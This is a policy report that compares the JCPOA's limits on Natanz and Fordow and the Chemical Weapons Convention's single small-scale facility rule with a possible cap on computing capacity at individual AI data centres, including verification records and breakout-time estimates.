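# Centrifuge limits and single-facility rules as precedents for capping AI computing sites

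## What the nuclear, chemical and AI limits have in common

Some arms-control agreements limit a dangerous technology by limiting where a state may use it. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, set limits on Natanz and Fordow, the two sites where Iran enriched uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, confines most production of its most dangerous class of chemicals to one small facility in each state that makes them. Since 2023, researchers have drafted agreements on where states and companies may keep the chips that run artificial intelligence. Such an agreement could include a site cap, a ceiling on the computing capacity allowed at a single AI facility.

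Enrichment plants, chemical laboratories and AI data centres all have ordinary uses, but the same equipment can often serve dangerous ones. They differ in how large the ordinary use is and in how quickly an operator can switch to a dangerous one.

### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, and 0.71 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 2 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons.

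Uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a centrifuge separates them by their small difference in weight. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker 2019), a training manual for nuclear inspectors, describes the machine as a hollow upright cylinder that spins at very high speed inside a vacuum casing. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. The spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, and a circulating flow carries the lighter and heavier fractions to opposite ends. Fixed tubes then draw off two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer.

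In Whitaker's worked example, a single centrifuge raises the enrichment of natural uranium only from 0.71 to 0.87 per cent, and it handles less than two kilograms a day. Operators therefore connect centrifuges in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow, an arrangement called a cascade. Eleven stages in the example enrich the uranium to 2.87 per cent, which is reactor fuel. Weapons material takes more stages, but not many more. Even early machines needed 30 to 40, according to Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp in Physics Today (2008).

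Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit does not measure energy. It expresses how much sorting a plant has done, given the masses and concentrations of what went in and what came out:

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, the waste and the feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 per cent uranium-235 takes about 6 kilograms of natural uranium and 3.8 SWU, if the waste contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235. One kilogram at 90 per cent takes roughly 200 kilograms of natural uranium and 200 SWU. A small centrifuge has a capacity of 5 to 30 SWU a year, and some larger designs have up to ten times as much.

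A fuel plant worries other governments because it could also make uranium for weapons. By Whitaker's rules of thumb, fuel for a large power reactor takes 100,000 to 150,000 SWU a year, while about 5,000 SWU yield a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors define as 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A plant that can supply one reactor could thus make 20 to 30 significant quantities a year. Physics Today gives a similar estimate of dozens of weapons a year.

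Enriching uranium for fuel also completes much of the work of enriching it for a bomb. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 3 per cent uranium-235 means removing about 767 of the other atoms, and reaching 90 per cent means removing only about 225 more. By the SWU formula, with waste at 0.25 per cent as before, about 60 per cent of the work is complete by the time the uranium reaches 3 per cent.

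Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons without alteration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that a fuel cascade and a weapons cascade differ in how operators connect the centrifuges. To switch from fuel to weapons material, operators can reconnect the centrifuges into a longer, narrower cascade, which takes time, or leave the pipes alone and feed the enriched product back through. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that the second method could start converting fuel into weapons material within days.

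The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civil nuclear programmes through accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its inventory of certain nuclear materials and the facilities connected with them, and the agency inspects those facilities and looks for signs of undeclared ones. According to Physics Today, safeguards are meant to detect misuse of a plant early enough for other governments to intervene. They cannot physically stop a government from misusing it. Rapid conversion of a plant leaves little time to intervene, and a secret plant could escape inspection because a centrifuge hall uses about as much electricity per square metre as a food-service building and can look like an ordinary industrial shed.

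### Schedule 1 chemicals

The CWC sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, or schedules, and Schedule 1 is the most restricted. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists the nerve agents sarin, soman, tabun and VX in Schedule 1, along with the sulfur mustards, which blister the skin. The criteria in the OPCW guidelines include past development or use as a weapon, high toxicity, a role as the last ingredient before a finished agent, and "little or no use" for purposes the treaty allows.

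The treaty permits some work with these chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. Protection is the main reason a government would want a nerve agent in its own laboratory. Britain closed its chemical weapons programme in the 1950s, according to *The truth about Porton Down*, a page from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Its scientists still make very small quantities of agents to develop medical countermeasures and test systems. Graham Pearson, who then ran the country's chemical defence establishment, told a member of parliament in a letter printed in Hansard (1992) that the British facility under the treaty would probably be a small area within his site. The chemicals also have a few civilian uses. For example, the UK government's *Schedule 1 licensing regime exemptions* cover chemicals in kits that test for paralytic shellfish poisoning.

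Legitimate uses of sarin require so little of it that the amount a government holds is evidence of its purpose. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. A government with tonnes of sarin cannot plausibly claim to be testing gas masks. Quantity does not reveal purpose in the same way for enriched uranium, because a civilian fuel plant has far more capacity than a bomb requires.

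The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Technical Secretariat receives declarations about Schedule 1 facilities and verifies them through inspections and on-site instruments, under rules in the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

### AI data centres

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of AI chips, which are processors made for the arithmetic that AI models need. Manufacturers mount several chips, often eight, in a server with memory and ordinary processors, and some newer designs join 72 in one cabinet. Fast links connect the chips within a server, and a network of cables and switches connects the servers. The rest of the site is largely power supply and cooling. One Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, draws up to about 700 watts, and the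 largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts.

Computing has two measures, capacity and total computation, much as the SWU measures both a centrifuge's capacity and the work needed to make a product. A convenient unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Total computation is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second in the number format common in training, so 10,000 of them running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed would complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

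Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up. In the basic form, the chips run a piece of text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual one, calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and shift every weight slightly. They repeat this over trillions of words. Inference runs a finished model to answer a user's request, with the weights fixed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each word-fragment processed and inference takes about 2, since inference skips tracing errors back and correcting the weights.

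AI training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do both. Some manufacturers sell chips specialised for inference, but general-purpose chips can switch between the two when the operator loads different software. A site's network affects its suitability for training more than its type of chip does. A large training run spreads one job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, whereas inference consists of many separate requests that a server or a small group of servers can handle alone. A site with slow links between its servers is therefore a poor place for a large training run, even if it has plenty of chips.

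The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the model's weights towards the better attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so a site that is training a model may spend much of its time on inference.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that large-scale AI development needs a great deal of physical equipment, which outsiders can detect, count and restrict in a way they cannot with data or algorithms. The board lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. It is more cautious about power meters and bandwidth monitors added to existing hardware, which could show energy use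 and communication patterns but not what the chips were calculating.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long it would take, after deciding to break a limit, to get what the limit was meant to prevent. For Iran, negotiators counted the time to get enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A usable weapon would take longer. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists the further steps, which include making the metal core, assembling the device and fitting it to a missile.

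The time needed to make one significant quantity depends on enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment of the starting uranium stock, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A plant that delivers 5,000 SWU a year needs about a year if it starts from natural uranium. If it starts with roughly a tonne of uranium enriched to 3 per cent, it needs about five and a half months, plus the time operators spend rearranging the cascades.

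A long breakout time is useful only if someone notices the breach with enough time left to respond. The usual estimate also assumes that the state uses its declared plants. US officials long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant, so the Congressional Research Service considers breakout an inaccurate measure of Iran's weapons capability.

For AI, the point at which breakout ends depends on what the drafters of an agreement fear. If they fear a model trained above a certain size, breakout ends when the training run does. If they fear many copies of an existing model at work, it may end as soon as the operator has loaded the model onto enough chips.

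### Five things an agreement can limit

An agreement can restrict the number of sites, the capacity at a site, the quality of the equipment, the stock of product, or the activities allowed. The table gives one example of each from the older agreements. The Iranian examples come from *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015).

| What the agreement limits | Example | What it could mean for AI |
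|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | One small-scale facility per state for most Schedule 1 production | A fixed list of permitted data centres |
| Capacity at a site | 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | A ceiling in H100-equivalents, which is a site cap |
| Quality of equipment | Only first-generation centrifuges for enrichment | A ban on chips above a given performance |
| Stock of product | 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | A limit on which trained models an operator may hold |
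| Activity allowed | No uranium enrichment at Fordow | Inference permitted, large training runs forbidden |

The limits depend on one another. A cap on the number of centrifuges does little if the operator can replace each one with a machine ten times as powerful, so the JCPOA also specified the model. A site cap in H100-equivalents would avoid this problem, since a faster chip counts for more. Breakout time depends on both capacity and stock, as the 5,000-SWU plant shows. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that the permitted Iranian stock was far too small to yield a bomb, so a breakout attempt would have required much more enrichment from natural uranium.

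AI has no close equivalent of that stock limit. The product of training is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A cap on each site also does not limit a state's total capacity unless something else restricts the number of sites. Ten data centres at the cap hold as many chips as one data centre ten times as large, although slower links between them make a joint training run harder.

Both older agreements applied several limits at once. The JCPOA capped Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium stock, and restricted which centrifuge models it could use and what it could do at Fordow. The CWC restricts the amount and purposes of Schedule 1 production, the facility used and the size of its reaction vessels. A rule that limits only the size of each AI site would use one of these kinds of limit. It is unclear how much of what the older limits achieved, and which of the inspection practices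 behind them, would carry over to such a rule.

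## The one-facility rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 to 2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Its drafters had to allow protective work with nerve agents while preventing a weapons programme. So in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, they limited how much a state could hold, where it could make the chemicals and what equipment it could use. States have since added only one short paragraph to Part VI, which eases the notice required for shipping tiny amounts of one toxin used in medical tests.

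### Limits on quantity, place and equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets two national limits on Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in any year through production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks combined. The limits are the same for states of every size.

Some states kept small amounts of chemical agent from the stockpiles they were destroying. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) put these withdrawals at 2.9 tonnes in total, out of about 70,500 tonnes of declared agent.

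With some exceptions, a state must make its Schedule 1 chemicals at a single small-scale facility that it has approved. The treaty defines "small-scale" by the volume of the reaction vessels. No vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total. A state could therefore install five vessels of 100 litres or ten of 50. The production lines must also not be set up for continuous operation, so operators have to make the chemicals in separate batches.

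The treaty text gives no reason for limiting equipment as well as output, but one clear practical advantage is that equipment is easier to check. An inspector who arrives between production runs has to estimate the year's output from records and idle equipment, but can measure the vessels on any day, just as inspectors could count AI chips that were switched off. Under Part VI, the vessel limits are among the things inspectors check on their first visit.

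Either kind of limit would be weak alone. A state with only small vessels could still make more than one tonne a year by running many batches, or by using a continuous line, which can produce far more than the vessel's volume suggests. If only output were limited, a state could build a large plant and run it well below capacity until it wanted weapons. The vessel limits rule out such spare capacity at the declared facility, so a government that wanted hundreds of tonnes of agent would have to build a much larger plant somewhere else.

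### The exceptions in paragraphs 10 to 12

The treaty allows each state more than one facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, though people often describe it as allowing only one. Paragraphs 10 to 12 of Part VI allow production at several kinds of site besides the single small-scale facility. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) lists the declared facilities a state may have: one single small-scale facility, one other facility for protective purposes, and one or more for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Small laboratories are allowed in addition to these.

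| Type of site | Permitted purposes | Number per state | Yearly production limit | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | One | No separate limit below the national tonne | Yes |
| Other protective facility (paragraph 10) | Protective | One | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facility (paragraph 11) | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No fixed number | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg at each | Yes |
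| Small laboratory (paragraph 12) | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No fixed number | Less than 100 g at each | No |

The vessel limits apply only to the single small-scale facility, while the other sites have yearly quantity limits. A state may have any number of paragraph 11 facilities, so only the national ceiling of one tonne limits their combined production.

The exemption for small laboratories does not cover protective work. A state that makes even 50 grams of nerve agent to test a filter must do so at a declared facility. The drafters probably saw protective work as the closest of the four purposes to weapons work, since it involves the same agents and often the same military laboratories.

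Few states use the exceptions that require a declaration. According to the OPCW, 24 states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024, so at least 20 of those states had only one. The common description of the rule is therefore legally wrong, but it is close to what most of these governments do.

### How the OPCW verifies a facility

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that plans a new single small-scale facility must declare it to the OPCW at least 180 days before operations begin. The declaration must include the precise location, a detailed technical description, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. States that already had a facility when they joined had 30 days to supply the same information. A state must also give 180 days' notice of any planned change to what it declared, such as installing a new vessel.

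Inspectors then make an initial visit to compare the facility with its declaration and check the vessel limits. The state and the OPCW also conclude a facility agreement, which is based on a common model and sets out detailed inspection procedures for the site. A new facility may not start work until the agreement is in place. This gives the OPCW some leverage, since a government that drags out the negotiation delays its own laboratory.

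A state may have only one facility, so it has to close the old one if it wants to move its work to a new building. In 2018 the OPCW adopted guidelines for checking that work at the old facility has stopped and for checking the new one.

Once a facility is running, the state files two declarations a year. The first is due at least 90 days before the year begins and lists the chemicals the facility expects to make, the quantities and the purposes. The second is due within 90 days after the year ends. For each chemical it gives the amounts made, used, received and shipped, the ingredients on the treaty's lists that went into production, the largest amount in storage at any time, and the amount left at the end. Inspectors can test these figures with simple arithmetic:

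stock at end of year = stock at start + made + received − used − shipped

If the result does not match what is in the store, someone has made a mistake or removed material. The entry for the largest amount in storage matters because the one-tonne limit applies throughout the year. A facility that held 1.2 tonnes in June and 0.3 tonnes in December would have exceeded it.

The OPCW also verifies declared facilities through inspections and on-site monitoring instruments. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors aim to confirm the declared quantities and, above all, that the total stays within one tonne. At the other declared facilities, they also check that operators make no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities fit the declared need, and that nothing is diverted to another use. The OPCW decides how often to visit based on the risk posed by the chemicals, the facility and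 the work, as the treaty sets no fixed number of visits.

### Managed access and confidentiality

Inspectors at a defence laboratory could learn secrets unrelated to a treaty violation, such as the weaknesses of a new gas mask. The treaty protects such secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed restrictions. The main rules for managed access are in Part X of the Verification Annex and apply to challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of any suspected site at another state's request.

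Under these rules the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The state cannot know in advance which buildings they will pick, so it still has a reason not to hide anything in any of them. If the state withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

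The rules for former weapons plants combine full and managed access. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities to the OPCW, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted uses. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires the owner of a plant to destroy all its specialised equipment as a condition of conversion. For the next ten years, inspectors may enter the converted facility at any time and observe every area, activity and piece of equipment. On the wider plant site, they have a right only to managed access.

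A separate Confidentiality Annex protects the information that inspectors take away and that states submit. It requires the OPCW to classify sensitive information and show it only to staff who need it for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and a Confidentiality Commission can settle disputes over alleged breaches. At the Commission's October 2025 session, the OPCW's deputy director-general called the confidentiality policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

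The confidentiality rules also affect everyday work. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) explains that states deliver confidential declarations through an official representative or over a secure electronic system. The public report on 2024 follows the rules too. It lists eight states that declared chemical weapons but names only seven, because the eighth asked the organisation to protect its identity. The report also gives the number of facilities the OPCW inspected, but not what any single facility made.

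### The record at declared facilities

In 2024, the latest year with full inspection figures, the OPCW inspected 11 of the 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities, or 39 per cent. It also inspected 18 per cent of the sites open to inspection for Schedule 2 chemicals and 3 per cent of those for Schedule 3. The Schedule 1 inspections were more thorough, taking about 21 inspector-days each, compared with about 8 at chemical plants that make none of the listed chemicals.

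The OPCW does not separate out the Schedule 1 facilities when it publishes the findings of its 200 industry inspections that year. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 inspections ended with issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state put more information in its declarations. Most of the problems therefore seem to have concerned paperwork. The number of inspections had still not recovered from the pandemic. The OPCW made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. These figures do not include visits to sites connected with weapons. The OPCW had made 3,518 of those visits by August 2025, according to a background paper by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

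Declarations of trade in Schedule 1 chemicals are also fairly reliable. For 2023, states declared 29 transfers, and both the sender and the receiver reported 28 of them. Reporting was much worse for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, which move in far larger amounts and are harder to account for because there are hundreds of shipments rather than a few dozen. Of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, 567 showed discrepancies between the two sides.

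Governments mostly file their declarations on time. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities met the October 2025 deadline for their 2026 plans. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that the other three, Belgium, Finland and Serbia, had filed by early November. Britain filed in August, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. The 24 include China, France, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United States, so governments that trust one another very little have accepted the procedure.

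None of this is a strong test of the rule, because a state that intended to make weapons would have little reason to do so in a building it had described to inspectors down to the size of each vessel. The most serious cases since 1997 have arisen outside the facilities that states had declared.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation coordinated by the OPCW then destroyed the declared chemicals.

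Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014, an OPCW team examined it for gaps and contradictions and questioned the Syrian authorities. In response, Syria amended the declaration 20 times and admitted to another production facility, four research and development facilities, work with six undeclared agents and a substantial amount of munitions. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The 19 open issues involved potentially large quantities of agents and weapons.

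In some places inspectors had stronger rights than the treaty normally gives them. In 2016 the OPCW's executive council decided that inspectors should visit two sites of Syria's military research centre twice a year, with access to every room. In 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites. Six years later Syria had still not explained this well enough for them to close the matter. The government also refused all access to a separate OPCW team trying to establish who had carried out chemical attacks.

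By reading Syria's declarations closely, the OPCW could tell that they were not accurate or complete, and it could identify the contradictions. But it could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them controlled the country.

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities began to cooperate. By July 2025 the OPCW (2025) had "no doubt" that the previous government had continuously tried to mislead it. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites beyond the declared 26 may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria's delegate said at the same meeting that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites.

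Some of the leads came from chemical weapons experts from the Assad government, who in August 2025 gave information about one location that held undeclared items. The area was too dangerous to visit that year, and inspectors reached it in 2026, according to the OPCW (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration.

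In July the executive council restored Syria's voting rights, which member states had suspended in 2021 over its repeated use of toxic gas. The Associated Press reports that no other member had ever received this punishment. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus's Role in Disposing of the Legacy of Assad's Programme* (2026, in Arabic) reports that in early November a search team identified equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons.

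Syria is not among the 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities, so inspectors had no site to visit there under the one-facility rule. The bombs and rockets became known more than twelve years after Syria joined the treaty, and only after its government had fallen.

### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with a discarded bottle of the agent. At Britain's request, the OPCW analysed samples and confirmed the British identification of the chemical. Britain held the Russian state responsible, which Russia denied. In 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning in Russia, and laboratories working for the OPCW found a related nerve agent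 in his samples.

Russia is not on the OPCW's list of states that declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. Its absence alone proves nothing, because a state has no facility to declare if it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals or makes less than 100 grams a year at each of its research laboratories.

The poisonings show that a rule about size would not help inspectors find small amounts of agent. Enough agent for an assassination fits in a small bottle, and a chemist could make it with ordinary laboratory equipment. Making it for that purpose is illegal in any quantity, but ceilings in tonnes and litres are suited to preventing the production of enough agent for use in war.

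### Challenge inspections, a power no state has used

Challenge inspections were meant for such cases, where one member suspects another of hiding something. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then delay their access to the site for up to 108 hours, while they monitor what leaves it.

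No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. The OPCW's latest full annual report, covering 2024, records no requests, though the organisation continued to train its staff for such inspections.

There are several plausible reasons. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser loses face if inspectors find nothing. The accuser may also have to reveal what its spies know to direct inspectors to the right building, and the accused state can retaliate with a request of its own. Timing is another difficulty, because a state given the minimum notice still has up to five days before inspectors enter. That is too short to dismantle a factory but may be long enough to clean a laboratory.

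Governments also had other options in both cases. For Syria, the executive council and the UN Security Council created special inspection arrangements. After Salisbury, Britain needed only independent analysis of samples from its own territory, which the OPCW could provide without entering Russia.

The lack of requests for challenge inspections is hard to interpret. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody could observe that. After almost 30 years, no real case has shown whether inspectors would get into a suspected site in time, or whether managed access would let them reach a firm conclusion.

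### Keeping Schedule 1 current

At the time of the Salisbury attack, the Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1. Using them as a weapon was still illegal, because the treaty's ban also covers unlisted chemicals. But the duties under Part VI to declare production and admit inspectors apply only to Schedule 1 chemicals.

Member states can change the treaty's lists through a simplified procedure that does not require each state to ratify the change. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made one proposal, and Russia made others. The OPCW's director-general issued evaluations of the proposals in December 2018 and January 2019, and the yearly conference of member states approved the changes on 27 November 2019. They took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after formal notice and about 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The changes added three families of chemicals and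 one individual chemical to Schedule 1. According to the OPCW, they were the first amendment to the treaty's lists since 1997.

Some laboratories might already have been working with the new chemicals, so the OPCW's guidance allowed existing work to continue and gave governments until 2 October 2020 to declare any facility they had not declared before. The facility would then receive an initial inspection, and the state was to conclude a facility agreement as soon as possible. If inspectors later found work from 2020 that a state had left out of its yearly declaration, they would keep the inspection file open until the state declared the work.

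Listing whole families of chemicals covers many variants at once, including ones nobody has made yet, but it does not cover everything. In October 2020 the OPCW reported that the agent in Navalny's samples resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. The treaty's general ban still applied to it, but a laboratory making it for permitted research would not have had to file a Schedule 1 declaration.

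## How the limits on Natanz and Fordow were set, 2002 to 2015

Other governments sought limits on Natanz and Fordow because Iran had built both enrichment plants in secret. These limits applied only to Iran, whereas the one-facility rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to every member.

Natanz became public knowledge in 2002, which started the crisis that the 2015 deal was meant to settle. Perkovich and colleagues describe two plants at the site, a larger one with room for 50,000 centrifuges and a smaller one where engineers test new models. By August 2015 the larger plant held more than 15,000 IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, and about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m.

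Fordow, which came to light in 2009, was much smaller than Natanz. Iran had installed about 2,700 IR-1s there by late 2013. Fordow's size was part of what alarmed other governments, because it was too small to fuel a power reactor but large enough to make material for a weapon. An IR-1 delivers about one SWU a year, and a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes 100,000 to 150,000 SWU. A full Natanz could have supplied between a third and a half of that each year, while Fordow would have needed roughly 40 to 55 years to produce it. Fordow could have made enough material for a weapon in less than two years from natural uranium, or in about ten months from uranium that Natanz had already enriched to reactor grade. Western governments believed that Iran had intended to enrich uranium at Fordow without declaring it.

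Fordow also lies inside a mountain. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, describe it as fortified to withstand most airstrikes. That weakened the case for relying on early warning. If inspectors had reported that Iran was rushing to enrich uranium for a bomb at Natanz, other governments could have threatened to destroy the plant. At Fordow that threat was less credible, and Iran might have been able to finish the work.

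Iran then used some of the Fordow centrifuges to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons material. Reaching 20 per cent means removing about 965 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, and removing only about 27 more brings it to 90 per cent.

### From the interim deal to Vienna

Britain, France and Germany originally wanted Iran to suspend its centrifuge programme for ten years, David Albright told the US Senate in his testimony *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015). Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that published many of the independent calculations on Iran's programme. He said it had taken 12 years to negotiate a compromise. During those years the UN Security Council passed a series of resolutions against Iran, starting in 2006, but Iran kept building centrifuges and had about 19,000 in place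 by early 2015.

The first agreement to slow the programme was the Joint Plan of Action, an interim deal that Iran and the six powers concluded in Geneva on 24 November 2013. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and diluted or converted its existing 20 per cent stock. Iran could still run roughly 9,000 centrifuges, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*.

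Iran soon complained that an American fact sheet misrepresented the interim deal, as the Carnegie Endowment (2015) recalled when a similar dispute seemed likely. On 2 April 2015, in Lausanne, the negotiators announced the outline of a final deal. The Arms Control Association's *News Analysis* reported that their joint statement contained little detail and that most of the published numbers came from a separate White House summary. According to that summary, Iran would do "limited research and development" on advanced centrifuges. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the work would continue and mentioned no limit. The final text dealt with this by naming each model and stating how many Iran could test, where, and from what date.

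According to the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the limits were meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon. US officials estimated this time at two to three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Albright reports that the administration used the 12-month target when it designed the centrifuge limits.

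The extra months would allow time to respond to a violation as well as detect it. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimated that inspectors would need perhaps two weeks to detect a violation that Iran did not try to hide. They would then have to confirm the finding with Iran and take it to the IAEA's board, and attempts to resolve the dispute could take several months. A breakout time of two or three months might therefore have run out before those attempts ended.

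Iran and the six powers concluded the final deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted the limits on enrichment and agreed to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would no longer be a good source of plutonium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. The parties also declared that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state. Even if the deal is not a legal precedent, it is still a useful technical example of how to limit a plant.

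### The limits in Annex I

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed by Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers and the European Union), sets out the enrichment limits in its first annex. Unless the annex specifies otherwise, the durations run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first set of steps. The ten-year limits would therefore have ended in January 2026 and the fifteen-year limits in January 2031.

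| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1s | 10 years |
| Places where Iran may enrich | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Centrifuges kept at Fordow | 1,044 IR-1s, none of them with uranium | 15 years |
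| Activity at Fordow | No enrichment, no enrichment research and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Research using uranium | Only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, in small numbers, with no build-up of enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Manufacture of the IR-6 and IR-8 | No series production until the end of year 8, then up to 200 of each a year, without rotors until the end of year 10 | Staged |
| Other methods of enrichment, such as lasers | None | 10 years |

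The cap of 5,060 cut the number of centrifuges Iran was running by almost half, from about 9,000. The stockpile limit cut Iran's enriched uranium by about 97 per cent, from roughly 10,000 kilograms. Chin and Lincy report that Iran met this limit mainly by sending enriched uranium abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Iran could also leave material in nuclear waste out of the count.

Fuel assemblies from Russia did not count towards the 300-kilogram limit. Fuel made in Iran could also be exempt if a technical group found that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. Albright thought exempting Iranian-made fuel was dangerous because he believed fresh fuel is easy to convert back, and he urged the United States to refuse such exemptions in almost every case.

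The deal did not limit natural uranium. According to Chin and Lincy, Iran had about 550 tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride on Implementation Day. That is enough raw material for dozens of weapons, so the limits had to slow its enrichment.

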